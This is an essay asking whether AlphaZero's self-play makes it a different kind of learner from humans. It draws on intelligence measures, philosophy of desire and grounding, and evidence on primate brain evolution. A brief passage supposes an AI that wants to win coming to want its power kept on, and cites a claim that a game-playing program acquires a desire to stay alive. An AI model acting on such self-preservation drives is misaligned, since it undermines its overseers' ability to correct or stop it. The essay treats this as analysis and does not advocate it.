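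A learner needs some inductive bias before it can draw any conclusion from experience, and sometimes it needs quite specific knowledge. Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle that may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn that lions are dangerous. This rules out the most literal reading of "only the pressures differ", on which the learner itself contributes nothing.

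A child and AlphaZero start with different learning procedures, even if past pressures shaped both. A defender of the environment can attribute an inborn fear of lions to our ancestors' encounters with lions, and can argue that pressure built the learners too. But if we put a child and AlphaZero in the same nursery, only the child would learn to talk. The history of their learning procedures would explain that difference but wouldn't remove it.

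We can't determine from theory how large that difference is. Nobody has derived how rich a world must be before general intelligence becomes an advantage, or how much of AlphaZero's procedure engineers would have to replace before it could learn from a child's everyday experience. The mathematics is consistent with a few modifications being enough and with a complete redesign being necessary.

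## Theory: what would make self-play a different kind of intelligence

Anyone who calls AlphaZero a different kind of intelligence has to say what intelligence is. Researchers who want a formal account usually start by defining it as either the ability to do well across a huge range of environments or the ability to learn something new with little built-in knowledge and little practice. Philosophers have added differences that neither definition measures, such as whether a system wants anything beyond its task and whether it understands the game it plays.

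### Success summed over environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula. They write $\pi$ for the agent and $\mu$ for an environment, which answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The agent's expected total reward in that environment is $V_\mu^\pi$, a number between 0 and 1. Its intelligence is then

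$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

The sum runs over every environment of this sort that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 10 is the right answer on an intelligence test. The weight depends on how long it takes to describe an environment, not on how hard it is to do well there. Go is very hard to play well, but it has few rules, so it would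 count for more than a game with pages of rules and an obvious winning strategy.

Legg and Hutter apply the measure to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It scores very low, because chess is a single term in the sum and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the action that has brought the most reward. AlphaZero's trained chess player would rank low for the same reason. AIXI, a theoretical agent that takes account of every environment it might be in and every future that might follow, gets the highest possible score, though no computer can run it exactly. The measure puts every agent, from one that acts at random to AIXI, on the same scale, so it can only show that one system has more intelligence than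 another.

### A ranking that flips

Suppose the three environments are a button game, Go and chess. In the button game, the player has to discover which of two buttons gives a reward. If the environments' shortest descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long (real ones would be far longer), their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist is perfect at chess and scores 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.4 in all three.

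- Specialist: 1/8 × 1 = 0.125
- Generalist: (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) × 0.4 = 0.35

The generalist wins easily. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with convenient commands for chess, the descriptions might be 3 bits long for the button game, 4 for Go and 1 for chess, giving weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/2.

- Specialist: 1/2 × 1 = 0.5
- Generalist: (1/8 + 1/16 + 1/2) × 0.4 = 0.275

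Now the specialist wins, although neither player has changed and no description has grown or shrunk by more than two bits.

Legg and Hutter recognise this problem, but point out that a program of fixed length can translate one language into another, so the choice of language can't change any description's length by more than the length of the translator. However, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit translator could change that weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for highly capable agents if the language is simple, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to single out one simple language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether, though it welcomes the idea of judging performance over many environments. Without that appeal,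 we would need some other reason to prefer one set of weights.

The choice of weights matters less for comparing AlphaZero with people than the toy case suggests. A person can do something useful in many environments where a trained AlphaZero can't take part, so AlphaZero would score higher only if board games had nearly all the weight. The choice matters more when two systems each do well in many environments where the other does badly.

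### Scoring the learner instead of the player

The agent in the formula may learn as it goes, so we can also score AlphaZero's learning procedure. In the toy case, the procedure would train one player for Go and another for chess, and score 1 in both. It would score 0 in the button game, because AlphaZero's look-ahead needs the exact rules in advance, and in this game the player has to discover the rule.

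| | Button game | Go | Chess | Total, first weights | Total, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained chess player | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| AlphaZero's learning procedure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |

With the first weights, the trained player scores far below the generalist, but the procedure that produced it scores slightly above. People who disagree about whether AlphaZero is narrow or fairly general could be judging different things, the trained player in one case and the procedure in the other.

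The procedure's score of 1 depends on leaving practice out of the score. Legg and Hutter add up reward from the agent's first moment, so clumsy early play lowers the total. If AlphaZero's millions of practice games took place inside the scored environment, and the environment gave out all its reward over the first thousand, the procedure would collect very little. We also have to decide whether an adult's earlier learning counts as unscored practice.

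Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. AlphaZero falls between the two. Its trained player would have been trained for the wrong game, but engineers could run the learning procedure on the new rules and have a new player within hours. That player would start again from random moves, whereas Kasparov would keep whatever he knew that still applied.

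### Efficiency at learning new skills

Free practice is the main concern of Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. François Chollet, then at Google, argued that developers can buy any level of skill in two ways, by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. He imagines a program that stores every situation it has met, along with a good response, and treats each new situation like the most similar one in its memory. With enough data, this program could master any video game, although it hardly generalises at all. Chollet therefore proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns what it already has into new skill. For a single task, a simplified version is

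$$\text{efficiency} \approx \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

He then considers this over a whole range of tasks, which he calls the system's scope.

On this definition, the trained AlphaZero player has no intelligence, however well it plays, because its parameters are fixed and it can't acquire new skills. Chollet compares a hand-written program to the ink and paper of a mathematical proof, because in both cases the intelligence lay in the process that produced it. For a learned player, that process includes the learning procedure, which acquires skills and so scores above zero. Chollet thinks chess skill misleads us about machines because in people it is a sign of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a broader ability to learn it.

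The procedure's score is probably low, since AlphaZero needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. But the comparison with people depends on how we count prior knowledge. Suppose, in invented units, that AlphaZero reaches skill 1 with 5 units of prior knowledge and 95 of experience, and that a person reaches skill 0.8 with 10 of each. If the difficulty is the same for both, AlphaZero's efficiency is 1/100 = 0.01 and the person's is 0.8/20 = 0.04. If we instead count the person's inborn and childhood understanding of space, objects and rivals as 150 units, the person's efficiency falls to 0.8/160 = 0.005, half of AlphaZero's. Chollet says that people have no specific predisposition for chess, which supports the lower estimate of prior knowledge, but also that they are unusually good at problems laid out on a flat surface, as chess is, which supports a higher one.

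Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility doesn't generalise, because nothing in the game is new to it. A system generalises locally if it handles new cases of a familiar task, and broadly if it handles a whole family of tasks, including situations its makers didn't foresee, without further human help. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet saw it only in living things. AlphaZero's trained player generalises locally, since there are far more chess positions than it could have met in training. Its learning procedure comes closer to broad generalisation because it mastered three games, but it falls short because its makers knew all three in advance and designed an encoding for each.

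Several later works accept the definition only in part. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, but agrees that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet also built ARC, a test made of abstract visual puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that Chollet does not take into account that all organisms keep themselves alive while they learn. It proposes dividing the gain in competence by the data, energy, development and time used, then multiplying the result by a term for how well the system stays viable. AlphaZero does nothing to keep itself running, so its score would be close to zero however efficiently it learned. This clearly distinguishes AlphaZero from an animal, but the difference comes from the viability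 term, which does not measure what AlphaZero's procedure could learn.

### Wants that reach beyond the board

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), Jebari and Lundborg argue that AlphaZero can't become a general agent because of what it desires. They use a standard philosophical model of action in which beliefs represent the world and desires set goals, so improving a system's beliefs doesn't give it new goals. They define a desire for something as a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring it about, which a machine can have without feeling anything. They attribute desires to a system whenever this helps to predict its behaviour.

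Jebari and Lundborg call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive. When the rabbit comes to believe that there is salad nearby, its hunger gives rise to a new desire to eat the salad, and elsewhere the same hunger would lead it to do something else. AlphaZero only wants to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches, they say, then with the right beliefs about the world it would try to talk people into playing. Their argument has five steps:

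1. An agent can act in many contexts only if it has productive desires.
2. The world can correct beliefs, but it can't correct desires. Someone who believes it is raining can look out of the window. Nothing outside the window will make them want rain unless they already want something that rain would help with.
3. A new desire must therefore come from an earlier desire or from an outside source, such as a programmer or natural selection.
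4. A desire that comes from an earlier one is never more productive than its source. Wanting to win can lead to wanting to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but wanting to move the pawn can't lead to wanting to win.
5. So AlphaZero can't turn itself into a general agent, however good it becomes at chess.

By this reasoning, our ancestors couldn't have done it either. Jebari and Lundborg accept this, and describe natural selection as a kind of programmer that gave animals productive desires over billions of years. Neither people nor AlphaZero produced their own first desires, but people were given hunger, fear and attachment, while AlphaZero was given the result of a board game. Their goals therefore differ, but someone who thinks that only the pressures differ could accept the whole argument. Jebari and Lundborg also treat generality as a matter of degree, with thermostats near the bottom, dogs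 much higher and some machines in between.

Step 4 depends on how we describe the first desire. If AlphaZero wanted to win its game and also knew about electricity, it might come to want the power to stay on, and this new desire could lead it to act outside chess. Jebari and Lundborg would answer that AlphaZero's desire concerns only the pieces on the board. But they attribute desires in order to predict behaviour, and here the broad desire and the narrow one predict the same behaviour. AlphaZero receives only board positions and produces only moves, so it would just play chess even if it wanted to win by any means. Its narrow behaviour could come from its inputs and outputs as easily as from its desires.

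*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether outside sources and the agent itself are as separate as step 3 suggests. A network that learns the video game StarCraft starts with no desires and ends up wanting to win, because the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts its parameters, has changed it. We can count the optimiser as an outside influence, or count the network and the optimiser together as a single agent that has acquired a desire through its own learning. This is the same as choosing between the trained player and the learning procedure. Jebari and Lundborg are right about AlphaZero's trained player, which can't acquire broader wants because nothing changes its parameters any more. The reply claims, without proving it, that a learner might develop general agency in a complex enough training environment,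 which is close to the conjecture that reward is enough.

A reader commented under the post that language models such as GPT-3 might learn to behave like agents because they learn to predict text that human agents wrote. Their wants would still come from outside, but nobody would have programmed them in directly.

Jebari and Lundborg argue that an animal that gets hurt learns to avoid many things that resemble the cause, while a program that loses at chess learns only about chess. They also discuss a game, described by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a program steers a character that rescues sheep and can be killed by a wolf. Tegmark says the program acquires a desire to stay alive. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned which moves score well, and would not avoid other predators. That is plausible for a program trained with one wolf in one maze, but one trained with hundreds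 of different predators might well avoid a new one. In that case, the narrowness they describe would come from the training.

Writers also disagree about what "superintelligent" means. Jebari and Lundborg call AlphaZero superintelligent with respect to its own desire. The objection in the reply is that a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would then be superintelligent too, since it would succeed almost everywhere. Legg and Hutter avoid this result because in their formula the environment sets the goal, and the agent has to do well whatever the goal is.

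### Whether AlphaGo plays Go

In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), the German philosopher Holger Lyre compares AI systems on three main dimensions that a single score would merge: how far they generalise, how much they learn for themselves, and how their internal states connect to the world, which he calls grounding. Deep Blue is near zero on all three. AlphaGo is much higher on self-learning, and AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero generalise further. None of them has any grounding beyond the game.

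Lyre's placement of AlphaZero on the generalisation axis fits the learning procedure. But the trained chess player can do no more kinds of task than Deep Blue, so it belongs beside Deep Blue on that axis.

Grounding could be a better candidate for a difference in kind. Lyre distinguishes three ways a symbol can be grounded. It can have a role in a system of rules, refer to something in the world, or belong to a practice that people share. A learner could not work out from grammar alone that the word "tree" refers to trees. A chess knight or a Go stone refers to nothing, and its meaning in the game lies in the role the rules give it. Lyre therefore thinks that AlphaGo could grasp everything essential to meaning within the game without any contact with the outside world.

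The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held, more strictly, that nobody can follow a rule without a shared practice. He imagined a god who creates an exact copy of part of England that lasts two minutes. One man in it does what a mathematician in England is doing at that moment. On Lyre's reading, this man isn't calculating, because there is no practice of mathematics around him, and by the same standard AlphaGo doesn't play Go. Lyre calls the view radical and sets its sceptical consequences aside.

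Even if Wittgenstein was right, his example doesn't show that AlphaGo is a different kind of learner. The two-minute man has the same brain as the mathematician in England. He lacks only a history and a community, which are features of his surroundings. Lyre expects that future machines that can converse and draw on what people have written could become real members of a language community.

Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, compares AlphaGo with animals in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021). Comparative psychologists say an animal shows insight when it seems to work out a solution before acting, rather than finding it by trial and error. Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search does part of this, because it builds possible scenarios and assesses them before choosing a move. But she finds that AlphaGo lacks another part of insight that some animals have, the ability to apply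 such thinking outside a single domain.

The mechanisms are similar only up to a point. AlphaGo's designers gave it the rules of Go, so the positions it imagines always follow correctly from the moves. An animal has to learn from experience what would happen if it pulled a branch or jumped a gap, and its predictions can be wrong. MuZero reduced this difference by learning its own model of each game.

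### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that we can rank humans and machines on one scale. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they refuse to combine the results into one score, because there are too many possible goals and environments and any way of sorting and weighting them is arbitrary. If one model gives a system a precise score, an equally plausible model will give it a very different one, as in the toy case with the two programming languages.

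Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest asking how familiar an intelligence is instead of placing it on a scale. A system is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by similar means. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, and AI is the strangest intelligence people have met, because it has a different architecture, no evolutionary past and goals imposed by its makers. It will combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Some image-recognition programs, for instance, misjudge pictures after changes no person can see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. The same point would apply to superhuman Go programs, which also have blind spots.

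AlphaZero is strange in this sense, both in how it works and in being brilliant at some things and incapable of others. But being strange means being unlike us, which is a matter of degree, and it doesn't establish a difference in learning ability.

Some comparisons also hold without a single scale. A system that does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, ranks higher under any set of positive weights. People don't outrank AlphaZero in this way, because AlphaZero is better at chess. Still, Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure, though they deny that there is a sharp break between narrow and general intelligence.

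### Degrees that can hide a difference in kind

This denial has wide support. Chollet describes general intelligence as a spectrum, and *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) uses his definition to argue that generality is a matter of degree. Lyre's dimensions are also continuous. Darwin similarly wrote that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind.

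AlphaZero could still differ from us in kind. In the toy case, AlphaZero's learning procedure scored 0 in the button game, 1 in Go and 1 in chess, for a total of 0.375. A learner that scored 0.25, 0.5 and 1 would have the same total, but it can make some progress in the button game, where AlphaZero's procedure can't make any however long it trains. The two therefore differ in learning ability even though their totals are equal. To find such differences, we have to look for individual environments where a procedure stays at zero whatever experience it gets.

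Even a score that stays at zero may have a superficial cause. AlphaZero's procedure fails at the button game because it needs to know the rules, and MuZero removed that requirement. To show that AlphaZero is a different kind of learner, one would have to find a failure that no modest change could fix.

### Whether humans are general

Several researchers doubt that human intelligence is general, although the comparison so far has treated people as generalists and AlphaZero as a specialist. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is devoted to processing information from the senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms on their measure of intelligence. According to *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was*, a Substack post, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and three colleagues proposed in February 2026 that the field abandon the concept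 of artificial general intelligence and embrace specialisation.

Chollet gives the most concrete evidence for human specialisation. People can find a route close to the shortest possible through a small number of points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can solve shape-fitting puzzles in two dimensions, struggle in three and are practically helpless in four. They can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, and they plan badly for anything more than a few years ahead. These results suggest that human problem-solving relies on brain mechanisms that evolved for navigating on the ground.

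Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the related point that what someone can achieve depends on their surroundings. A person in the deep sea, or at the centre of a star, can achieve almost nothing. Faulting a chess program for failing at our tasks would be as unfair as a dolphin faulting us for failing at its tasks.

These are good reasons not to treat people as universally intelligent, but they don't show that people are as narrow as AlphaZero. People who can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads can do it on paper, and they have built machines that exceed their own abilities, including calculators and AlphaZero itself. Chollet, who insists that human intelligence is specialised, is also struck by how far human abilities extend beyond the conditions that shaped them. People can learn to play the piano and solve problems in linear algebra, although their distant ancestors did neither.

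If people are specialists with an unusually wide speciality, the gap between them and AlphaZero looks more like one of breadth, as we would expect if the pressures made the difference. But that view also has to account for why human learning produced abilities well outside its original environment, such as playing the piano and doing algebra, while AlphaZero's trained player has none outside its game. Chollet's explanation is that evolution necessarily selects for adaptability. The rules of chess never changed while AlphaZero was training, so being able to adapt to new rules would not have helped it win more games. Changing the rules during training would reward adaptability, but the network would still have to find a way to apply what it had learned under one set of rules to the next.

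## Evolutionary and comparative evidence on what shaped human intelligence

Anyone who thinks that only the pressures differ has to say which pressures made human intelligence so broad. Biologists have proposed several, but can't yet tell from the evidence which are right. One is competition with rivals who keep getting cleverer, which is close to what drives AlphaZero's self-play. The others have little or no counterpart in board games.

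### Degree and kind in animals

The argument about whether AlphaZero differs from people in kind resembles an older one about animals. Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the difference between human and animal minds is "one of degree and not of kind". Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) disagree in *Darwin's mistake*. They argue that the deep biological continuity between humans and other animals hides an equally deep break between human minds and all others.

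Penn and colleagues locate the break between human and animal minds in reasoning about relations. A child shown two identical cups can learn to match them with two identical shoes rather than with a shoe and a hat. Shoes look nothing like cups, so the child has to notice that each pair is made up of identical things. Penn and colleagues think people can do this systematically because human thought comes close to a physical symbol system, a machine that stores symbols and recombines them by rules, as a computer does. But *Darwin's mistake* describes a discontinuity in "the degree to which" humans and animals approximate such a system, so its case for a difference in kind still depends on a difference of degree. In *why are we so odd?!*, the slides for a 2011 talk, Penn quotes Darwin's own view that the gap would remain "immense" even if people had improved an ape as much as they have improved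 the dog.

Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, replies that the break between human and animal minds looks sharp only because all our closest relatives have died out. If we could test Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, we might find a series of small steps. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, points out that nobody knows which childhood experiences lead to relational thought, and that animals might get further if we gave them those experiences. If they did, the apparent difference in learning ability would be partly a difference in upbringing.

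If Penn and colleagues are right, natural selection must have produced the break between human and animal minds, starting from an ape, in the six million years or so since our line separated from that of the chimpanzee. In that case, pressures can produce a difference in kind between two learners, as the intermediate position on AlphaZero holds.

### Rivals, food and other people's knowledge

Most research on the pressures that shaped human intelligence tries to explain brain size, because researchers can estimate it from fossil skulls. Brains in the human line tripled in size over about four million years, even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy.

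The social hypothesis, which Alison Jolly and Nicholas Humphrey proposed and Robin Dunbar developed, attributes this growth in brain size to life in groups. An animal that has to form alliances, detect deception and outmanoeuvre rivals gains from a better brain, and its rivals' brains are improving too. Self-play creates the same kind of autocurriculum. The ecological hypothesis holds that the main problem was getting food, such as fruit that is scattered and ripens at different times. The cultural hypothesis, associated with Joseph Henrich, holds that our ancestors needed large brains to learn what other people already knew.

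Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, model how culture could lead to larger brains. Larger brains can hold more knowledge, and the more useful knowledge a group has, the more an individual gains from a brain that can absorb it. According to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, the speed of human brain growth and its demands on the body seem to call for a runaway process like this, and the two main hypotheses for what could produce one are social competition and cultural learning. The hypotheses can be combined. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that the cultural explanation works for any skill that is hard to learn, has to be copied accurately and helps its owner to reproduce. Both making tools and manipulating rivals would qualify.

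Researchers usually test these ideas by comparing species. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size, while several measures of social life did not. *Why big brains?*, a later analysis, confirms strong links between diet and brain size in primates, but also finds links with two measures of sociality. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*.

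The answer depends partly on how one measures brain size. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses and found that sociality was associated with the absolute size of the brain and of the neocortex, its folded outer layer, whereas diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, argues that primates' brains grew as they came to rely on large groups for protection against predators, but that only species that ate more fruit could grow much larger brains.

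The pattern changes again outside the primates. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* supports the social hypothesis, while *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* supports the ecological one in squid, octopuses and their relatives. Octopuses mostly live alone, so a complex social life can't be necessary for a large brain.

These correlations don't show what caused what. Large groups may favour larger brains, or animals whose brains grew for another reason may be able to live in larger groups. In Shultz and Dunbar's own causal analysis, neocortex size predicts group size. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, note that whatever enlarged the brains of other primates may not have enlarged ours, which leaves researchers with effectively one data point. *Evolving a Field* criticises many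 accounts of the human case as stories composed after the fact, and discusses an alternative in which ancestral bodies and brains adjusted to new conditions within each lifetime before any genetic change.

### The same tests for apes and toddlers

Brain size is only an indirect measure of intelligence, so Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) compared behaviour directly. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out where a person was looking.

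On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, children succeeded about 74% of the time and both ape species about a third of the time. If human brains simply had more general problem-solving power, the children should have led on both sets of tasks. The results fit the cultural hypothesis best, and Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have an early, specialised talent for social learning, which gives children access to what other people know.

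However, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and had been handling objects for far longer than the children. If intelligence is measured by how efficiently a learner turns experience into skill, as Chollet proposes, the tie on the physical tasks could count as a win for the children. The experimenters were also human, which gave the children an advantage over the apes on the social tasks. Testing two-year-olds also can't show what adults eventually do with what they learn.

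Results from other species make the test harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons. The monkeys scored much like the apes, although their brains are far smaller. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for ravens, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago and whose brains are organised quite differently. Perhaps similar pressures produced similar abilities in very different brains, as someone who stresses the environment would expect. But the test may also be too coarse to detect real differences between these animals. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* counts ten further primate species tested with all or part of the battery, but testing more species will not help if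 the tasks are too coarse.

### A model of brain growth

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) tried to get beyond correlations by simulating how brains grow and evolve. Each simulated female has a limited supply of energy, which she divides among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, and she uses those skills to get more energy. Genes control how she divides the energy at each age, and those genes evolve.

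In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female obtains energy by meeting four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against a rival, or with a partner against another pair. They tried every mixture of the four, and the one that best reproduced a human body and brain was 60% alone against nature, 30% cooperation against nature, 10% competition between groups and almost no one-to-one competition. It gave an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to that of an average woman. The percentages describe how often each challenge came up, not how much it contributed to brain growth. Cooperation actually made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills and save the energy a larger brain would need.

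In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) explains why rivals contributed so little. When everyone becomes more skilled, the gains cancel out, but nature doesn't become more skilled in response. To see the difference in a toy version, suppose an individual's share of the available food is her skill divided by the sum of her skill and the opposition's, and each unit of skill uses up 0.1 units of food.

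| | Share of food | Cost of skill | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 1 against nature, difficulty 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Skill 2 against nature, difficulty 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Skill 1 against a rival with skill 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Skill 2 against a rival with skill 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Skill 2 against a rival with skill 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Each rival gains if she alone doubles her skill, so both do it, and both end up with less food than before. In the full model, one-to-one competition produced smaller bodies than ours, sometimes with larger brains. More frequent competition could make energy so hard to get that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile, and females reproduced early instead.

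AlphaZero's self-play consists entirely of one-to-one competition, yet it didn't collapse in this way, because its network doesn't grow as it gains skill and its electricity supply doesn't depend on winning. An arms race that ruins an animal can therefore continue for as long as engineers keep the computers running. If the model is right, AlphaZero was trained almost entirely under a pressure that contributed very little to the growth of human brains.

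That conclusion is far from secure. In The Scientist's *what made human brains so big*, David Geary of the University of Missouri calls the finding "likely premature" because he doubts that the model correctly captures how hard it is to live in groups. The model also leaves out culture, although its results suggest that culture may have played a role. In the model, human-sized brains evolved only when additional skill kept bringing large benefits as individuals learned more. Culture could make this possible, since a learner surrounded by knowledgeable people always has something useful left to learn. McElreath considers the results consistent with the cultural hypothesis but calls the connection speculative.

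The model's close match to our adult brain and body is also weaker evidence than it looks, because González-Forero and Gardner chose the mixture of challenges to produce it. The model is better than a simple fit because it also gives roughly the right lengths for childhood and adolescence, although some of its other settings were adjusted by hand to match human growth.

### Brains as a by-product

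*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) shows that natural selection in this model favoured having more egg follicles while the brain grew. All females in the model have the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and their fertility depends only on how many mature follicles they have. Selection never acts directly on brain size or skill. Brains grow because genes that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. When González-Forero removed this link from the equations, the brain didn't evolve at all.

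This follows from the model's assumptions, which González-Forero and Gómez-Robles concede is perhaps obvious in hindsight. A real brain that helped its owner escape leopards would affect survival, so selection would favour it directly. González-Forero himself says the model illustrates why our brains could have grown but does not establish why they did. The 2025 paper has the same lead author, so it isn't independent confirmation.

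AlphaZero's knowledge of king safety is a by-product in the same sense, since its training never rewards king safety directly. Both cases fit the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

But González-Forero's simulations also count against the idea that selection pressure alone determines the result. Selection always favoured more follicles. Brains evolved to match the sizes of those of seven extinct and living species only because he changed the conditions in which individuals grew up, which altered how brain and follicles developed together. Ancestry mattered too. Under the same pressure, and in conditions that otherwise led to a human-sized brain, a population descended from small-bodied ancestors could lose its brain altogether.

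González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model's history with the fossils and found several mismatches. The simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early. On the way to *Homo habilis*, the simulated brain swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram, which the researchers consider unrealistic. Fossils can reveal such errors, but they can't confirm the model's mixture of challenges. Stone tools and traces of fire give some idea of what our ancestors could do, but skulls don't show how much time they spent foraging alone.

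### What evolution gives a newborn

Whatever the pressures were, most of their effects had to reach each new child through the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that the genome is far too small to list a brain's connections. In round numbers, a human brain has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of which neuron each synapse leads to would need

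$$10^{14} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

The human genome has 3 billion bases, which can carry at most 6 billion bits. A full list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit, even if the genome encoded nothing else.

The genome must therefore contain compact rules for wiring a brain, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. He thinks that most animal behaviour comes from these inherited rules, and that the resulting structure lets young animals learn so quickly. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of innate abilities, a spider that can build a web soon after birth and a monkey that fears snakes.

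AlphaZero starts with nothing like a spider's inborn knowledge of how to build webs, although its convolutional design is itself a compact built-in rule. If Zador is right, its millions of chess games had to supply both what evolution gives a person and what a player learns in a lifetime. But it learned only chess from them, while a newborn's brain is prepared for faces, speech, objects and much else.

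The bottleneck also means that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, since learning doesn't change the genes it passes on. Some AI researchers think this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time natural selection takes to make one. Culture lets people pass on some of what they learn. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, each generation would inherit the equivalent of more than 100,000 adjustments from the one before. On this account, ordinary brains became far more powerful once their learning could accumulate, so our ancestors didn't need a fundamentally new kind of brain.

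The figures are only illustrative, and critics dispute the history. Many animals teach their young or let them learn by imitation, and monkeys have brain cells that respond both when they act and when they watch another animal do the same thing. The ability to pass on some learning is therefore much older than humans, and it didn't cause a take-off in monkeys. Something else may have been needed first, perhaps ideas and techniques that could themselves spread, compete and improve. We can't settle this by studying what is unusual about people today, because human genes have also adapted to thousands of generations of culture.

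AlphaZero avoids this waste within a training run because all its chess games trained one network, which never had to start over. Between runs, only the engineers' design carries over, so each new network inherits less than any animal does.

### Pressures that self-play lacks

Set beside these accounts of human evolution, self-play on a board is missing most of the list.

| Pressure on our ancestors | In AlphaZero's self-play |
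|---|---|
| Rivals who improve | Present, since the opponent is the current version of the same network |
| Partners to cooperate with | Absent, because one side's gain is always the other's loss |
| Teachers and inherited knowledge | Absent, because no player demonstrates or explains anything to another |
| A changing world | Absent, because the rules stay fixed |
| A body to keep alive | Absent, because a defeat costs the program nothing it needs in order to continue |

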